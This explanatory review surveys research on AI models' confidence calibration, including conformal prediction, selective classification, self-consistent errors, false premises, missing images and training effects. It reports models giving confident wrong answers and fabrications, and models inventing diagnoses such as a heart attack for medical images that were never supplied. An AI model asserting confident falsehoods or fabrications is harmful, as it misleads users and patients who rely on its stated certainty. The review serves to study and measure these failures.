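Researchers can also ask a model for a range that is 99 percent likely to contain the answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using estimation questions from school science competitions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answer to each is a power of ten. On 500 test questions, the models' 99 percent ranges contained the true answer only about 65 percent of the time.

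The models tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small and newer ones have since replaced them, so the 65 percent figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Requesting a higher confidence level hardly changed how often the ranges were right. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true answer 63 percent of the time when it was asked for 90 percent confidence, 59 percent when asked for 95, and 64 percent when asked for 99. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of the range of plausible answers, without the extremes on either side.

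They also repaired the ranges with a method called conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of questions with known answers:

1. For each of these questions, measure how far the true answer lies outside the model's range. (The distance is negative if the answer lies inside.)
2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest. For *n* questions and a target of 99 percent, take the one in position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up.
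3. Widen every new range by that distance at both ends.

The widened ranges contained the correct answer close to 99 percent of the time. With 500 known answers, the method uses the 496th smallest distance, so the few worst misses determine how wide every range is. The guarantee also requires new questions to be similar enough to the known ones that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference.

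A simpler way to reduce these errors doesn't require questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reply with a single whole number, took the probability the model gave to each possible number, and collected the most probable numbers until their probabilities added up to 99 percent. This cut the error rate from 36 to 10 percent, which is still ten times the 1 percent that 99 percent confidence implies.

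### Confident errors as a share of all answers

Some reported error rates at high confidence are calculated as a share of all answers, rather than of the high-confidence answers alone. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law in early 2026, asking for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10. Its "high-confidence error rate" is the share of all 60 cases in which a chatbot gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10. The rate was 6.7 percent for ChatGPT, 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 31.7 percent for Meta AI.

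The error rate among verdicts rated 9 or 10 must be at least that high, because some verdicts may have been rated below 9. The accuracy figures raise this minimum slightly. ChatGPT got seven cases wrong, four of them with a rating of 9 or 10. The other three errors were rated below 9, so at most 57 verdicts were rated 9 or 10, and at least 7 percent of those were wrong. The same calculation gives at least 16 percent for Perplexity.

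Meta AI's result is the most worrying because it gave a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10 in all 19 cases it got wrong. One of these verdicts, rated 10, treated a question as settled even though India's Supreme Court had recalled the relevant ruling. A confidence threshold could not have caught any of these errors without blocking at least some verdicts rated 9.

The test provides only limited evidence about answers given with 99 percent confidence. A score of nine out of ten is not a probability of 99 percent. John and colleagues also told each chatbot to act as a senior jurist and reach a definitive verdict, which they acknowledge may have raised the scores.

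A result that combines answers across a very wide range of confidence can also be hard to use near 99 percent. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the person who wrote a text. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25 percent or more, it named the right author 87 percent of the time. This figure doesn't show whether the other 13 percent were mostly hesitant guesses or included many near-certain ones.

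### When every answer gets top confidence

A confidence threshold screens out few wrong answers if a model rates nearly every answer above it. In the preregistered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) 524 trivia questions and requested a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. On average, the models gave 91.7 percent of their answers a confidence of 95 or more, but they answered only 59 to 76 percent of the questions correctly.

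Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time and states at least 95 percent confidence in 92 percent of its answers. Even if every answer below 95 percent confidence were wrong, about 24 percent of the rest would be wrong. A 95 percent threshold removes few errors because few answers fall below it. Across more than 500 answers, two of the seven models never stated a confidence below 50 percent.

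Rescaling can't fix this, because turning every 95 into a 70 would make average confidence match accuracy but still give right and wrong answers the same number. Cacioli also tried replacing the numbers with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". That prompt disrupted the answers themselves, and accuracy fell below 5 percent in five of the seven models.

The models did have some information about difficulty, since the average confidence of the seven was higher on questions that more of them got right, with a correlation of 0.50. Their confidence in individual answers reflected very little of this information. Cacioli used one short prompt per format and always took the model's most likely output, so a different prompt might elicit more of it.

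Other tests have found similar gaps. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on a hard exam with ten options per question. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) measured an expected calibration error of 72.6 points for Kimi K2, which was right 23.3 percent of the time. If the model was overconfident in every confidence band, its average stated confidence was about 96 percent.

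Size alone doesn't prevent a model's confidence scores from clustering near the top of the scale. None of the 123 answers that GPT-5.6-sol, a leading commercial model, gave in the clean document test had a confidence below 90, so a threshold of 90 would have accepted all 21 of its errors.

### Models that do better

Stated confidence is sometimes more reliable than this. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that no model could train on them. A quarter asked about physical situations, a quarter needed precise arithmetic, and a quarter asked for a particular word from a well-known text. The rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models each answered every question three times.

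Each model's Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model's expected score is lowest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. Random guessing, with confidence correctly stated as 25 percent, scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

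These scores limit how many near-certain errors there could have been, though they don't give the error rate at 99 percent confidence. A wrong answer at 99 percent adds 0.98 to the sum. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.103, so such errors can have made up at most 10.5 percent of all its answers. The true share was probably much lower, since less confident errors and correct answers given with less confidence also add to the score. The model was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

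One human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and one minute per question, and answered 70.5 percent correctly. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, almost the same as those of the two best models. One person isn't a representative sample, but the result suggests that the best models are now about as good as a careful human at judging what they know, at least on questions like these.

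It is doubtful that this skill carries over to other work. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score on these 200 questions. In the document test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean stated confidence on the clean folders was 99.9, but 18 of its 122 answers were wrong.

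## How often are outputs wrong when a computed score says 99 percent?

A classifier's near-certain outputs can be wrong far less than 1 percent of the time when the data resemble its training data. In *Recognition Confidence Analysis of Handwritten Chinese Character with CNN*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) ran a neural network on 827,685 handwritten characters and recorded the class probability of each answer. That probability was 0.99 or more for 671,585 characters, or 81 percent. Of those answers, 1,107 differed from the label, an error rate of 0.16 percent.

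| Class probability | Characters | Answer differs from label | Error rate | Of these, faulty labels | Error rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 137,791 | 824 | 0.60% | 434 | 0.3% |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 160,136 | 186 | 0.12% | 177 | 0.006% |
| 0.9999 to 1 | 373,658 | 97 | 0.03% | 97 | 0% |
| All at 0.99 or more | 671,585 | 1,107 | 0.16% | 708 | 0.06% |

He and colleagues blamed faulty labels for 708 of the 1,107 apparent errors, including every one in the highest band. The corrected rates are probably a little too low, because when the network reproduced a wrong label, its answer still counted as correct. The conditions were also close to ideal. The network was right on nearly 98 percent of all the characters, and it had trained on some 10 million others, many from the same collections as the test.

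### Repairing the average with one number

The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 were much less reliable. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, their overconfident 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5 percentage points. They reduced it to 1.3 points with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number, *T*, before the softmax:

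confidence = the largest value of softmax(logits ÷ T).

The researchers chose the *T* that gave the correct labels the highest overall probability on images the network had not trained on. A *T* above 1 lowers every confidence but doesn't change the predicted labels. The same method cut the calibration error of a 152-layer network from 5.5 to 1.9 points on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

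An average gap of 1.3 points is still larger than the 1 percent error rate expected at 99 percent confidence. Guo and colleagues also grouped outputs into 15 equal confidence bands. The highest band ran from 93.3 to 100 percent, so their averages can't show how often outputs at 99 percent were wrong.

With only two labels, temperature scaling changes which outputs are accepted in the same way as moving the threshold. If *T* is 2, a score of 0.99 drops to 0.91, and only scores that started at about 0.9999 or more still reach 0.99. A team could accept the same outputs by keeping the original scores and raising the threshold to about 0.9999.

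With more than two labels, temperature scaling can also change which of two outputs has the higher confidence, because it changes how much the unlikely labels affect each confidence score. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that scaling usually helped rank correct outputs above wrong ones. But the ranking tended to get worse when *T* was above 1, the setting that corrects overconfidence.

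Their results also qualify the 2017 finding that deeper and wider networks are more overconfident. Across the 523 classifiers, size was almost uncorrelated with calibration error, though within a single family of designs the correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks before and after temperature scaling, since a general tendency toward high or low confidence can hide other differences between them.

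### Thresholds chosen for 99 percent accuracy

Much of the later work on classifiers starts from a target accuracy and looks for the threshold that reaches it, which may not be 0.99. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, did this in three steps:

1. Sort about 5,000 labeled images by the network's class probability.
2. Try a threshold and use the exact binomial method to calculate an upper limit for the error rate among the images above it.
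3. If the limit is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise try a higher one. Each try halves the remaining range, so 13 are enough for 5,000 images.

The method allows a 0.1 percent chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit, and divides that chance among the thresholds it tries, so that one is unlikely to pass by luck. On CIFAR-10, which has only 10 categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 1 percent. With the resulting threshold, the network answered on 78.6 percent of about 5,000 new images, and 0.92 percent of those answers were wrong. Without a threshold, it was wrong about 6.5 percent of the time. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) reports almost the same result for another network, which answered on 79.8 percent of images and got 1.05 percent of those wrong.

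ImageNet is harder. *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach* (2022) compares four methods for deciding which answers to accept, using networks that were right about 75 percent of the time overall. Among the 40 percent of images with the highest confidence, 3.8 to 4.8 percent of the answers were wrong. The best of the 523 classifiers in the study by Galil and colleagues reached 99 percent accuracy on the 47 percent of images it was most confident about. It was a vision transformer, an image network with the same basic design as a language model. No other type of network reached that accuracy on more than 30 percent of the images.

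EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network, did not reach 95 percent accuracy at any level of coverage, even when only its most confident answers were counted. If it gave any images a class probability of 0.99 or more, more than 5 percent of those answers were wrong. Faulty labels may account for some of the errors, but the vision transformers were scored against the same labels.

### Why a stricter threshold may not help

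A confidence threshold removes errors only if errors tend to have lower confidence than correct outputs. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

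AUROC does not measure calibration. Galil and colleagues describe an imaginary stock predictor that is right 40 percent of the time and always gives its correct predictions a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4. These confidence scores are badly calibrated, but the AUROC is 1, and discarding predictions with confidence below 0.5 removes every error.

A model can also have a good AUROC and a high error rate among its most confident outputs. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. 80 of the wrong answers have the lowest confidence scores of all 1,000 answers, and the other 20 have the highest. The AUROC is 0.80, which would look respectable in most studies. The best possible threshold rejects the 80 and accepts everything else, which leaves 20 errors in 920 answers, or 2.2 percent. Any higher threshold increases the error rate, because it rejects correct answers before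 it rejects any of the 20 confident errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also warns that methods tuned for AUROC may not be the most accurate on the cases they accept.

Research on language models' confidence scores often reports AUROC or another measure of ranking. These results can show that a score is unreliable, but they do not give the error rate at 99 percent.

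### Token probability after written reasoning

Token probability is a fairly good guide to whether an answer is correct when a model answers directly. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images. Scores based on token probability were often the best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones when the models answered directly. Writing out their reasoning first usually made the models more accurate, but it made these scores worse at ranking the answers.

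This seems to happen because the reasoning settles the answer before the model gives it. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, and the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. As the reasoning converged on 3, the probability of that answer rose higher than when the model answered directly.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that five reasoning models produced 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Much of this later text rechecks or rephrases that answer. A token probability above 0.99 at the end is therefore unsurprising even if the answer is wrong, and requiring one will filter out few answers.

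Welch and colleagues also checked whether longer reasoning in itself raised confidence, and found that it went with lower confidence on average. When the models reasoned, agreement among ten samples remained a much better guide to correctness than token probability, and often improved. That makes sense, because each sample contains its own reasoning and can reach a different conclusion.

### Wrong answers that do not vary

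Agreement among samples does not reveal self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives by default and repeats in all 15 samples. Tan and colleagues drew the samples at a temperature of 0.5 and found that these errors did not become rarer in larger models on either trivia or science questions.

The temperature used in sampling is the same *T* that divides the logits in temperature scaling. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, which makes the most likely answer even more likely. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 90 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first answer's probability to 98.8 percent. The chance that all 15 samples give that answer rises from 21 to 83 percent. A team can therefore raise the agreement score by lowering the temperature, without making the model more accurate.

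Semantic entropy is a popular measure of disagreement among samples. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × ln p),

where *p* is the probability of a group. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If two meanings are equally likely, it is about 0.69. Higher values are supposed to warn of an error.

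Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy and three other methods on four models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set. AUROC here measures how well each method separates errors from correct answers.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
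| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Small classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors largely because of how the researchers selected them. When all samples agree, the entropy is close to its minimum, so such an error can at best tie with a correct answer that the model also repeats every time. Some correct answers vary in meaning across samples and so have higher entropy than the error, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

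The drop in the other three methods is more informative because their scores do not depend on agreement. The trained classifier did best, but it needs labeled examples and access to the model's internals. Its AUROC was even lower when it was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Self-consistent errors also tend to differ between models, so a second model has some chance of catching them.

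None of this gives the error rate among unanimous answers. Tan and colleagues fixed the numbers of correct and wrong answers in their detection tests, so the proportions don't show how often each occurs in use. The four models in the table date from 2024 and had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, though the comparison of model sizes went up to 72 billion.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

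A model might repeat an error because it never learned the fact. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for confident errors that ignorance can't explain. They asked small open models each question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. Then they asked those questions again with a different introduction, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate. The models got 3.7 to 13.9 percent of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

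Between 9 and 43 percent of such errors counted as highly certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The researchers used three measures of certainty:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's
- semantic entropy, with low values counting as certain

For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors, counting a high-confidence error and a low-confidence correct answer as equally bad. They used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

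This threshold is not 0.99. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same kind of error, reported a threshold of only 0.5 for one Mistral model, and about 20 percent of that model's errors exceeded it. In the version of the model trained to follow instructions, about 20 percent of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. This is the reported figure closest to the near-certain range, but it includes errors with probabilities below 0.99.

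The earlier study compared the confident errors that each model made under two different introductions and found more overlap than chance would produce. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, 27 percent of the confident errors found under either introduction appeared under both, compared with less than 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size.

### From a share of errors to an error rate

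The 9 to 43 percent is a share of errors, not of confident answers. Turning it into an error rate above the threshold takes two more numbers. If *e* is the overall error rate, *h* the share of errors above the threshold and *r* the share of correct answers above it, then

error rate above the threshold = e × h ÷ (e × h + (1 − e) × r).

The two figures differed widely in the handwriting test. The network got about 2.3 percent of all characters wrong, and just under 6 percent of those errors had a class probability of 0.99 or more. But 83 percent of the correct answers also had a probability that high, so only 0.16 percent of all answers at that level were wrong. If the network had been wrong half the time, with the same shares of errors and correct answers at that level, more than 6 percent of the answers there would have been wrong.

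For the Mistral base model in *HACK*, the formula gives a rough minimum. On one set of questions that it had shown it could answer, it was wrong about 9 percent of the time after the change of introduction, and about 40 percent of those errors were above the threshold for first-token probability. Confident errors therefore made up nearly 4 percent of its answers. Even if all its correct answers were above the threshold too, about 4 percent of the confident answers were wrong. (The two inputs come from overlapping but different sets of introductions, so the result is approximate.)

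This minimum applies to the threshold that Simhi and colleagues chose, and the error rate at 0.99 could be lower. It also excludes questions that the model could not answer, which would add errors. The models in both studies had 7 to 27 billion parameters and came out in 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

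## Among near-certain outputs, where do the errors gather, and why?

Most errors among near-certain outputs can come from a small group of cases that confidence scores don't distinguish from the rest. Suppose a system gives 100,000 outputs with at least 99 percent confidence. In 98,000 ordinary cases, 0.1 percent of the outputs are wrong, which gives 98 errors. In the other 2,000 cases, which mislead the model, 60 percent are wrong, which gives 1,200 errors. The total error rate is 1.3 percent, close to what 99 percent confidence implies, but about 92 percent of the errors are in 2 percent of the cases.

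Each output in this example has either a 0.1 percent or a 60 percent chance of being wrong, and 1.3 percent is the average. Eliminating every error in the ordinary cases would lower the overall error rate only to 1.2 percent. A random check of 299 outputs would include about six from the misleading group, probably too few for anyone to notice that they belong together. Machine-learning researchers call errors like these "unknown unknowns" because the model is wrong and its confidence doesn't reveal it.

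Real data show a milder split. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) has models choose between two candidates and uses two separate questions to check whether they know the facts involved. At the higher of two settings, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly 2.6 percent of the time when it knew both facts, 28 percent when it knew one, and in 9 of 16 cases when it knew neither. Cases with at least one fact it didn't know made up 14 percent of the total but 64 percent of the errors. These figures cover answers at every level of confidence, so the split among near-certain answers could differ.

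### Widespread misconceptions

Some false claims are common in the text that models learn from. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Confidence Manifold* that models state misconceptions, such as Sydney being Australia's capital, as fluently as facts. On standard questions, semantic entropy and the probability a model gives that its answer is true detected errors about as well as small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. On questions designed around misconceptions, the classifiers did far better, so the outputs were much less useful for detecting errors.

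Asking a model the same question again often produces the same misconception. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from a Claude Sonnet model. All three new samples supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases, including a false account of where ambulances originated. These are self-consistent errors, though the audit is too small to show how common they are.

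Models from different companies can also make the same confident error. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models did this on graduate-level science questions. In one comparison with 12 shared wrong answers, average agreement among samples was about 85 percent for GPT-4.1 and 78 percent for Claude. The overlap was not statistically significant. Some of these errors may come from faulty answer keys, since all four models answered D to one question whose listed answer is B.

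Misconceptions are probably the easiest of these errors to reduce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that models copy errors from their training text, but that later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Questions with a false premise or no answer

If a question assumes something false, any direct answer to it is wrong. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and which developers can build into apps. On ordinary factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 percent and did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

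They then asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. It answered 69 percent of them with a stated confidence of 80 or more, compared with 7 to 26 percent for three open models of similar size. It declined only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable questions, so it could answer normal questions but rarely recognised the faulty ones. (A program judged whether the model had challenged the premise by looking for set phrases, so it may have missed some challenges.) A classifier that used 15 visible features of the answers, such as length and hedging, barely did better than chance at separating confident errors from confident correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.55.

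False premises that real people write are particularly hard to detect. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. The models' confidence in their answers separated sound questions from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58, close to chance, so a stricter confidence threshold would do little to remove the faulty questions. Asking the models directly whether the premise was true raised the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.67 for four of them, but the fifth did worse than chance.

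Confidence was much more useful when Wagner asked one of the models about invented countries, with an AUROC of 0.90. The model's confidence dropped at names it had never seen, so the questions most likely to produce confident errors are the ones that sound normal.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four families of open models, stated confidence was higher for fabrications than for correct answers. The AUROC was 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than chance (0.5). Raising the confidence threshold would therefore tend to keep the fabrications and reject the correct answers.

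A question can also lack an answer because part of the input is missing. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about images that were never supplied. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in tests, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often reported urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. The models gave no numerical confidence, so their confidence here is judged from their wording. A failed upload in a hospital system could produce this kind of output.

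*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the problem to training data in which the image is never missing. A model that ignores images can also do almost as well on the training objective as one that uses them, because the question often gives enough information. At least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46 percent of the study's questions. When the image is missing, a model answers as if it had received the one most likely to accompany that question. People tend to collect images that show something remarkable, which would explain the bias toward disease.

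### Long chains of reasoning

A small mistake early in a chain of reasoning can make a wrong conclusion look well supported. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models from 2025 failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims, and 37 to 70 percent when the request was a demand.

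The researchers read 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 57 percent of them, the written reasoning contained expressions of doubt. In 82 percent of those, the model made a minor error while assembling its evidence, then built on that error to reach a coherent, confident conclusion. A reader who sees only the final answer may not know that the reasoning contained doubts.

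The same thing happens to scored confidence. Welch and colleagues found that, as the reasoning progressed, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was correct or wrong. They also found that repeating an answer in the reasoning raised its probability substantially.

### Groups with misleading cues

Doctors often treat fluid around a lung with a chest tube, so an X-ray classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies this case and four others in which a cue usually goes with a label but misleads for some group.

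Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy on all five data sets, but in the groups where a cue misled the classifier, accuracy rose less or fell. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with negation words as the misleading cue. When the classifier answered only the half of cases with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a set of celebrity photos, where the task was to identify hair colour and the misleading cue was gender, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

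To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each output a margin, which is its confidence if the output is correct and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold removes the outputs with margins near zero, leaving confident correct outputs at one end of the distribution and confident errors at the other. In most groups the correct outputs far outnumber the errors at these ends, so accuracy improves. In a group where the model is usually wrong, the confident errors are more numerous, and they make up a growing share of the remaining outputs as the threshold rises.

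For two-label tasks, confidence is measured as ½ × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the class probability, so a probability of 0.99 corresponds to about 2.3. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 for the ordinary group and at −0.25 for the misled group.

| Threshold (class probability) | Error rate, ordinary group | Error rate, misled group |
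|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.7% | 69% |
| 0.99 | 0.03% | 79% |

The threshold still reduces errors overall in this example, because 21 percent of the ordinary group passes it, compared with only 2.6 percent of the misled group. But the outputs from the misled group that do pass are even less trustworthy than that group's outputs as a whole.

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including bell curves, raising the confidence threshold increases a group's accuracy if at least half of the group's outputs are right without a threshold, and lowers it otherwise. When they trained classifiers to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group, a higher threshold improved accuracy in every group. That training requires group labels, which developers often lack.

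Current language models can also follow a misleading cue. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six of them match three written answers to their writers' ages. Three models did about as well as chance or worse, with an average confidence of 73 to 88 percent. One got all three wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with 14 expected by chance, so it was following some misleading cue. Claude Fable 5 was right 94 percent of the time, with an average confidence of only 67 percent. The test used only three texts, so the results may not hold for others.

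### High scores that are high partly by luck

Errors can gather among the highest-scored outputs even when the confidence scores have no overall bias. Suppose 1,000 outputs each have a 99 percent chance of being right and get a score of 99. Another 9,000 each have a 90 percent chance, but their scores are noisy: 80 percent of them get the correct score of 90, 10 percent get 99, and 10 percent get 81. The scores for these 9,000 still average 90, so they are unbiased. But 1,900 outputs now have a score of 99, and about 100 of them can be expected to be wrong, an error rate of about 5 percent rather than 1 percent.

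A threshold of 99 accepts the 1,000 good outputs and 900 of the others. About 10 of the good ones and 90 of the others are wrong, so the error rate among the 1,900 accepted outputs is about 5.3 percent. The threshold selects scores that are too high and rejects those that are too low, so the errors in the scores no longer cancel out.

The effect grows when a system generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest reported confidence. Suppose every candidate has an 80 percent chance of being right, and the confidence scores are unrelated to correctness and follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 6 points. The highest of 10 scores will average about 89, and the highest of 100 about 95, but the chosen answer still has an 80 percent chance of being right however many candidates the system generates.

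Real scores usually carry some information about correctness, which makes the effect smaller. It disappears only if the scores contain no noise or someone has already corrected them against outcomes at the same level.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues show that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed score answers this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for "I don't know".

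"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes instructions that state a confidence level, *t*, and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 9 points at 90 percent and would be 99 points at 99 percent, whereas ordinary scoring usually deducts nothing for a wrong answer.

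The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but it doesn't fully explain why they state 99 percent confidence. These tests don't score confidence, so a model could guess and state 5 percent without losing points.

Models also start guessing before developers optimise them for such tests. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model fresh from its initial training will get arbitrary facts wrong at least about as often as those facts appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. But such guesses often change from one attempt to the next, and repeated sampling can catch those that do. Asked three times for Kalai's own birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

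### How the training method changes confidence

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well, and this gives it a reason to be more certain than the evidence allows. Suppose that for questions of a certain kind, the right answer is "yes" 70 percent of the time, and nothing in the questions shows which ones. A model says "yes" with probability *p*. If it gets one point for each right answer, its average reward is

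0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest when *p* is 1. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, minimises this loss instead:

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest when *p* is 0.7, the true share. (Supervised training can still inflate confidence, as it did in the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues.)

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument in general form in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same seven tasks for 1,600 steps each, using a different method for each copy. One copy received supervised fine-tuning. Another received GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers with a higher reward than the model's other answers to the same question. The third received DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They argue that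 PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning that also limits the size of each update, should inflate confidence too, but they did not test it.

The first two columns of figures are averages over the seven tasks. The last two cover yes-or-no questions about a short passage. Xie and colleagues sorted those answers by confidence into ten equal-sized groups, and the last two columns combine the groups whose average confidence was 0.99 or more.

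| Training | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Share of answers in the near-certain groups | Wrong in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.3 points | 0.806 | 90% | 12.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.4 points | 0.879 | 10% | 0.6% |
| GRPO | 13.5 points | 0.809 | 90% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 11.7 points | 0.785 | 90% | 7.4% |

Only the supervised model has an error rate below 1 percent on its near-certain answers, and it achieves this by assigning such high confidence to far fewer answers. The test questions resembled its training questions, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

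The experiment doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the original overconfidence, because Qwen3-4B had already gone through GRPO and the experiment included no measurement from before that training. Further GRPO or DPO slightly lowered the model's calibration error, mostly because accuracy rose.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice exam questions, the instruction-trained versions had an expected calibration error 15.8 points higher on average than the versions that had only learned to predict text. The training accounted for 13.1 points and the chat format for the other 2.7. Instruction training usually combines supervised and reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't show which of them caused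 the increase.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

A chat model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a possible answer, either in the model's previous turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so the model had not necessarily chosen the answer it was judging.

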